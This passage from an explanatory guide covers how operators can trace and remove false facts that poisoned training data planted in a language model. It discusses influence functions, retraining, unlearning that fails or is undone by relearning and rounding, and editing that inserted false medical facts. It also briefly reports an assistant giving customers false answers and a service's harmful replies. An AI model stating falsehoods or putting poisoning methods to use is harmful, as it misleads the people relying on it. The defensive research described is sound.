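A text search fails if the harmful examples do not mention the claim. *Influence functions* offer another way to connect an answer to its training data. They estimate how much worse the model would predict an answer *q* if a training example *z* had been left out:

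increase in loss on *q* ≈ ∇*L*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L* lists how the loss on one example responds to a small change in each weight, and *H* describes how those responses change as the weights change, calculated over the whole training set. A large positive result means training on *z* helped the model learn *q*. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so practical methods use rough approximations.

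McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, use similar mathematics to estimate the effect of removing data, but warn that it carries no guarantee for neural networks. *Delta-Influence* (2024) used influence functions to trace poisoned data in image classifiers. An operator should treat the highest-scoring examples as possible sources of the damage, and check by retraining without them.

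### Retraining without the false examples

Retraining from a clean checkpoint on data without the poison keeps the good changes, and it removes the false claim completely if staff have found all the false examples. This is a modest job for the heater company, which fine-tunes on 5,000 conversations, but a developer whose pre-training data contained the poison might have to repeat months of work.

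A repair can fail if it misses some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 per cent of a training set and found that retraining did not remove the effects even after they had identified and deleted 80 per cent of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the model relearns the trigger from the remaining poison.

Those experiments used triggers, which clean examples seldom contradict. A false fact may be easier to remove if the data contain enough true statements. The heater company had 15 false and 45 true conversations about its warranty. Deleting 12 of the false ones would cut the false share from 25 to about 6 per cent, which might well be enough. But if a collection has 36 false pages and four true ones about a bridge, deleting 29 of the false pages still leaves seven, or 64 per cent of the remaining pages.

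### Training on corrections

Adding true examples looks simpler than finding every false one. It works well on the direct question, but Tian and Rizoiu found that it can fail to repair decisions that depend on the fact. They ran two versions of the test:

| Original poisoning | Preferred the true capital after correction | Correct in the game after correction |
|---|---|---|
| False statements replaced true ones | 96–100% | 11% |
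| False statements added beside true ones | 99% | 83% |

Guessing among eight cities would score 12.5 per cent, so models in the first row could no longer use the fact at all. They rarely chose the false capital. Their yes-or-no answers had become close to random, whereas models that had never been poisoned scored 88 per cent after the same corrections.

The second row is probably closer to what most operators will face, because users' false claims normally appear alongside true ones. The severe result came from three runs in which the researchers had also swapped capitals among the targeted countries, an unusually confusing kind of poison. That result is still a good reason to repeat the task-based tests after a correction instead of relying on the direct question alone.

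Developers cannot rely on further ordinary training to remove the falsehood. In one experiment, 2,048 further updates on text that did not mention the affected countries raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

### Unlearning and direct editing

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the effect of particular examples without the expense of retraining. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it by comparison with a retrained model. If *D* is all the training data and *F* the part to forget, then

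Unlearn(model trained on *D*, *F*) ≈ model trained on *D* without *F*

Some critics complain that researchers often use the word "unlearning" for methods that only stop a model from giving an answer. Suppose an assistant that answers questions about heaters has learned the false claim that a two-year warranty lasts ten years. If it refused to discuss warranties, it would never repeat the claim, so it would pass many published tests of forgetting. A retrained assistant would tell the customer that the warranty lasts two years.

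Current methods do not reliably meet this definition for poisoned data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which a real operator would rarely have, and no method removed every kind of poison. Results are usually worse when the operator has found only some of the poisoned examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods deteriorate rapidly when the operator has identified less than 80 per cent of the poison. But *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found one method that removed a trigger with only 10 per cent of the poison identified.

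Forgotten material often comes back, especially a problem for a model that keeps learning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), brief retraining on the forgotten subjects restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after two popular unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning.

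Compressing a model can have the same effect. Operators often round weights to save memory, and unlearning may change a weight by less than the rounding does. In an example from *FIT to Forget* (2026), a weight of 2.301 becomes 2.413 after unlearning, but rounding turns both into 2.286. An operator should therefore test the compressed version that users will receive.

Newer methods are more durable. With *RepSelect* (2026), neither rounding nor further training on harmless text raised the probability of the forgotten answers by more than 0.1 points. McKinney and colleagues found that further training weakened their method's effect, but they could often restore it with little computation by applying the same change to the weights again. In a test about fictitious authors, which the original model had learned about through fine-tuning, their method also came close to reproducing the behavior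 of a retrained model. This is encouraging for operators because false claims from users would often enter through fine-tuning too.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that unlearning data through a series of separate removals makes a model progressively less useful, and suggests removing everything together each time. It also says that a removal request can itself contain poison. Letting users trigger unlearning would therefore give attackers another way to damage the model.

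*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends testing for remaining traces by giving the repaired model and a model that never learned the material the same small amount of training on it. If the repaired model learns it consistently faster, it has probably kept some traces. This is a better test than asking the question again, but it requires a clean model, and an operator who has one may be able to use that model instead of the repaired one.

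Direct weight editing could in principle change "ten years" back to "two years" in a few minutes. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A repair could be just as precise. But Slocum and colleagues found that editing mostly failed to make a model use a new fact consistently, and a correction made by editing may have the same problem. Churina and colleagues tried to restore true answers by replacing a model's internal states and only partly succeeded. Editing is best used as a stopgap until the operator can roll back or retrain the model.

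### Telling the people who got wrong answers

Repairing the model doesn't help people who have already acted on its false answers. Suppose the heater company used the faulty checkpoint for ten days. About 130 conversations would have been about the warranty's length. If the model gave the false answer in a quarter of them, about 33 customers would now believe they are covered for ten years, and a few may have turned down a repair plan for that reason.

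The company can find these customers if its logs record which checkpoint produced each reply. It should tell them what the assistant got wrong and when, what the correct answer is, and how to get help if they relied on the false one. It doesn't need to trace the source first. Whether it should honour the longer warranty is a separate legal question, but customers can't raise it if they don't know about the error.

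A service that removes identities from its logs may have to put a notice in the product instead of contacting affected users directly. OpenAI published its first explanation two days after it recognised the problem, but neither of its accounts mentions contacting people who had received harmful replies. It would have been hard to decide whom to contact, because the fault was one of tone and the service had hundreds of millions of users. A false fact is easier to search for, and when it concerns health or money, the operator has a stronger duty to find the people who received it.

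Staff also need to exclude the faulty replies from the next training set and delete any memory notes based on them.
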